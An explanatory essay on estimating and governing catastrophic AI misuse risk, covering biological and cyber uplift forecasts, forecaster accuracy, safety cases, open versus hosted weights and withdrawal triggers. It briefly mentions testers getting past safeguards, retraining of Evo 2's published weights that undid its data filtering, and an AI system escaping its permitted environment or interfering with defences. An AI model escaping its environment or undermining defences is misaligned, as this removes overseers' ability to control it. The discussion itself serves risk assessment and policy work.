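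Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. The median expert's conditional forecast then implied an annual risk of 1.5%. Yet when Parry and colleagues surveyed a different panel later that year, its median was 0.3%, even though their question also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. Perhaps forecasters had decided that the test mattered less than it once seemed to, or perhaps people find a capability more alarming in a hypothetical question than in a product they already use. Developers should be careful about planning to adopt a conditional forecast once its condition is met.

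### Cyber models and their 2026 successors

Modellers of cyberattacks have more data. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of attack, from phishing to espionage. They estimated the expected damage from each by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage from a success. In their models, the AI systems of late 2025 increased the expected damage for seven of the nine.

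Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one of the nine models. The researchers had invited 43 people and nine accepted. For the other eight models, a language model simulated five different experts. Where the researchers could compare the two, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The resulting increases in total risk could differ more than tenfold. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) also found that simulated experts matched human experts better on probabilities than on counts. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

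Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, add a factor for how the developer releases the model. They estimate that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year in cyber damage, nearly three quarters of it from common crime such as phishing. To keep the total below $1 billion, a developer would have to limit attackers' exposure to the model to about 1.5% of what public access would give them. Anterola and colleagues chose many of the inputs themselves, present the figures as illustrations, and leave out AI's benefits to defenders.

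They decline to give a similar figure for biology, where researchers have too few past attacks to check any part of the product. Their biological model does correct one common mistake, though. Attackers who have several ways to complete a step need only one of them to work. If the routes are independent, the chance of getting through is

p = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…

If three routes each work 10% of the time, independently of one another, the chance that at least one works is 27%. An analyst who considered only one route would underestimate the risk.

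### Scoring the forecasters

Forecasters can build a record on questions that are answered within a few years. Parry and colleagues ranked their panel on 12 questions about the Active Site laboratory trial. The most accurate fifth had put the annual risk of a large outbreak at 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for the whole panel, and lowered it to 0.10% after seeing the trial's results. Their accuracy is a modest reason to prefer the lower figures, but someone who is good at predicting how students will do in a laboratory may have no special insight into terrorists. The first forecasts also varied widely around the panel's median, with the middle half running from 0.005% to 1%.

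The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored forecasts on 38 questions from a 2022 contest with 169 participants. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, but both underestimated AI progress. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that experts gave probabilities of 21%, 25% and 44% to the scores AI reached on three benchmarks, while superforecasters gave 9%, 7% and 20%. Participants also spent four months debating long-run risks, with incentives to share their best arguments. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither group changed the other's views much.

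The final outcome gives almost no basis for scoring forecasts. Suppose one forecaster puts the annual risk of catastrophe at 0.3% and another at 3%. A year without a catastrophe favours the first by a factor of 0.997/0.97, or about 1.03. Reaching 20 to 1 would take about 109 such years, with the risk unchanged throughout.

Broader definitions of catastrophe let people check forecasts sooner, but the results are less informative. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts in late 2025. Without new safeguards, the experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years, and every risk more than 5%. Those probabilities imply that, on average, at least two of the 24 would cause catastrophic harm by late 2030. "Catastrophic" could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses,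 or severe damage to something intangible such as democracy. Anterola and colleagues cite an estimate that cybercrime already costs about $500 billion a year, so if accumulated losses count, a 20% rise would meet the $100 billion threshold. The risk categories also overlap, so one event could count under two of them.

Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as a summary of what experts believe, not as calibrated frequencies. The top risk, AI with dangerous capabilities, has a mean estimate of 21.5%, with a 95% interval from 16.9% to 26.4%. That interval reflects uncertainty about the panel's average opinion, and the probability of the catastrophe itself is much more uncertain.

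### Safety cases

A decision-maker needs to know what a risk estimate depends on as well as how large it is. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, recommend the safety case, a document that the nuclear and aviation industries already use. It sets out claim by claim why a system poses an acceptably low risk in a particular use, and gives the evidence for each claim. The developer writes the case, someone else reviews it, and the people deciding on release read the case and the review. They are supposed to assume that the system is unsafe unless the argument convinces them otherwise.

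Buhl and colleagues sketch an example of a safety case. Its objective is that the chance of the system causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths stays below one in 10 million per year. The developer argues that the system lacks the abilities it would need to cause such an event, making a separate claim about each dangerous ability and supporting it with evaluations and red-team reports. The case also states its scope, including how much the system may improve through better supporting software before the developer has to write a new case.

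By the rule of three, it would take 30 million years without such an event to establish that objective from experience. Nearly all the confidence must therefore come from the argument, which could be wrong. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg worked out the consequence in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), a paper on risks such as those from particle accelerators. The overall risk is

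P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe | argument sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe | argument flawed) × P(flawed).

Suppose a reviewer is 99% sure that the argument is sound, and thinks the annual risk would be one in 1,000 if it were flawed. The total annual risk is then about one in 99,000, roughly 100 times the stated objective. Further tests of the same kind would hardly change this figure, but finding and removing a flaw in the argument could.

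Critics say safety cases give false assurance, and Buhl and colleagues acknowledge there is little empirical evidence of how well they work. A safety case can't supply the missing outcome data. Its main advantage over a bare probability is that a reviewer can see which claim each test supports and which claims have no support.

### Acting before confirmation

People who accept the same estimates can still disagree about what to do. Some would hold off on restrictions until there is evidence of marginal risk, meaning the harm a model adds beyond what people could already do without it. The studies partly support this position. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) described research on AI and biological threats as young and often speculative, and the largest laboratory trial since then found no significant uplift. Restrictions also have drawbacks, for example when a filter blocks a vaccine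 researcher. Rules based on a mistaken theory of the danger could have those drawbacks and still leave the real route to harm open.

But waiting can make the evidence harder to get. Jackson and colleagues expect attacks carried out without AI to become harder to find, because people are building AI into ordinary work in ways outsiders can't see. Researchers would then have no baseline for measuring marginal risk. In their review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) conclude that uplift exists, but mainly in digital work so far. Someone who waits for clear evidence of uplift in laboratory work may get it only after the last barrier to an attack has gone.

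Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that a high standard of proof favours inaction and leads governments to neglect risks that are hard to study. The companies that would face regulation also control much of the evidence, and tobacco companies showed how an industry can use doubt to delay rules.

Acting on uncertain estimates can make sense, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose safeguards cost society $1 billion a year, an epidemic would kill 100,000 people, and a government values preventing each death at $10 million. The epidemic would then cost $1 trillion, so the safeguards are worth having if they lower its annual probability by more than 0.1 percentage points. The experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's study expected a reduction of 0.85 points in one scenario. The government doesn't need to know whether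 the true figure is 0.5 or 1.5, because the safeguards are worth having either way. If the experts' estimate were ten times too high, though, the safeguards would cost slightly more than they were worth.

But plausibility alone is a poor guide, because people can describe a plausible catastrophe for almost any technology, and for many restrictions on technology too. A government that acted on all of them could not set priorities. Casper and colleagues largely avoid this problem, because the regulations they propose are mostly ways to learn more about the risks.

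In *Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Rishi Bommasani and colleagues centre their proposal on producing evidence. They want governments to encourage testing before release, require more disclosure, protect outside researchers and monitor harm after release. This appeals to both sceptics and people worried about AI risk, since they should both want better data. At present, a developer that looks hard for problems has more bad news to report than one that doesn't look, and the proposal would also correct that imbalance.

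Still, a duty to produce evidence doesn't determine how it must be used. A developer could publish worrying results from an uplift trial and release the model anyway. Reporting rules also can't reveal how often a capable attacker kills thousands of people unless such attacks happen. Governments would need to specify which decisions follow from the evidence they can get.

Sayash Kapoor, Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan put more weight on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they call it the most neglected defence against AI risks. Resilience helps even when nobody knows which model is dangerous. Faster software repairs, disease surveillance and screening of DNA orders would help against an attacker who used a hosted model, a downloaded one or none at all. Officials can also test many of these defences against ordinary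 outbreaks and intrusions.

Resilience takes years to build, though, while models can improve in months, so a government that relied on it alone might not have its defences ready in time. Resilience also offers less protection against an AI system that could interfere with the defences.

Requiring evidence from developers and building resilience are worthwhile on almost any view of the risk, because they impose relatively little burden if the danger turns out to be small. It is harder to agree on whether to restrict a model that many people want to use, and the answer depends heavily on whether the developer could reverse its decision later.

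### Hosted models and released weights

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can add a filter, limit access or switch the model off. Once it publishes the weights, other people have copies that it can't recall.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a new model has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and that a dangerous model adds a 1% chance of catastrophe in each year that attackers can use it. If the model is hosted and a warning comes after one year, the developer withdraws it.

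| Type of release | Chance that a warning comes | Added risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted | 100% | 0.2% |
| Hosted | 50% | 1.1% |
| Hosted | 0% | 1.9% |
| Published weights | Any | 1.9% |

The hosted model carries about a tenth of the other's risk when there is a reliable warning, but the same risk when there is none. Being able to withdraw a model is therefore only useful if something would prompt the developer to do it. Ten years is a long time for attackers to keep using one model, but a shorter period gives the same pattern.

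Safeguards built into published weights can also fail after release. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, excluded viruses known to infect humans from its training data. Chan and colleagues describe how other researchers retrained the published model on such viruses and gave it a modest ability that the filtering was meant to prevent. Evo 2's developers could not undo the retraining.

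Good reasons to publish weights include independent research and freedom from a single supplier. A developer could keep both options open by hosting a model for a year, studying how people misuse it, and publishing the weights only if the results are reassuring. Hosting isn't fully reversible either, because thieves may copy the weights and users keep whatever they have learned.

### Triggers for withdrawal

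The FDA can withdraw a drug when its confirmatory trial fails. AI models have no such trial, so the trigger for withdrawing one has to be the failure of an assumption the developer relied on when it decided to release the model. A safety case lists these assumptions, and the developer can say in advance what would undermine each one.

| Premise | Finding that would undermine it | Possible response |
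|---|---|---|
| The model gives attackers little help | A new uplift trial cannot rule out an effect above the agreed limit | Restrict access to vetted users |
| Safeguards stop most dangerous requests | Testers find a reliable way past them that the developer cannot quickly close | Switch off the affected abilities |
| Staff would notice serious misuse | They miss most of the test accounts planted by an auditor | Limit access until detection improves |
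| The model stays within its permitted environment | One confirmed escape | Suspend that kind of use |
| The evidence is up to date | The developer misses the deadline for a promised study | Let permission to offer the model lapse |

The trigger in the last row follows the FDA's rule on neglected trials. It may be the most useful trigger for AI because it can apply before anyone is harmed or has proved that the model is dangerous. It also removes the developer's incentive to delay a study that might go badly. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop thought that new evidence, such as a novel attack campaign or a much more capable AI model, should prompt an update to a risk model, and that updating on a fixed schedule would not be enough.

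A trigger also has to specify whether statistical doubt counts for or against acting. Anterola and colleagues propose stronger safeguards once the lower confidence bound on a model's success rate in a simulated network attack is above zero, a rule intended to keep one lucky run from deciding the matter. But with the method they use, any success puts the lower bound above zero, so one lucky run would still set off the trigger. One success in ten attempts, for example, gives a lower bound of 0.25%.

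A regulator could instead require the developer to show that the upper bound on the model's success rate is below some limit. A model that failed all ten attempts would have a 95% upper bound of 26%, so it would not meet a limit of 5%. This rule would put the burden of proof on the developer to show safety, instead of on the regulator to show danger, as a rule based on the lower bound does. The choice of bound matters more in small trials because the two bounds are further apart.

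If there were too many sensitive triggers, people would soon learn to ignore the alarms. A developer with 20 independent triggers, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm in a year, would have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm that year. The first response should therefore usually be a restriction that the developer can lift after investigating, with full withdrawal reserved for findings that it can't explain or repair.

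The developer loses money by withdrawing a model, so it shouldn't be the only judge of whether a trigger has been met. Jackson and colleagues add that an organisation that sells services to a developer shouldn't also audit it. According to Anterola and colleagues, California's SB 53 penalises developers for breaking their own published frameworks, but not for missing an industry-wide standard. A company would therefore face less legal risk if it kept the triggers in its framework vague, because precise ones would give the state something to enforce.
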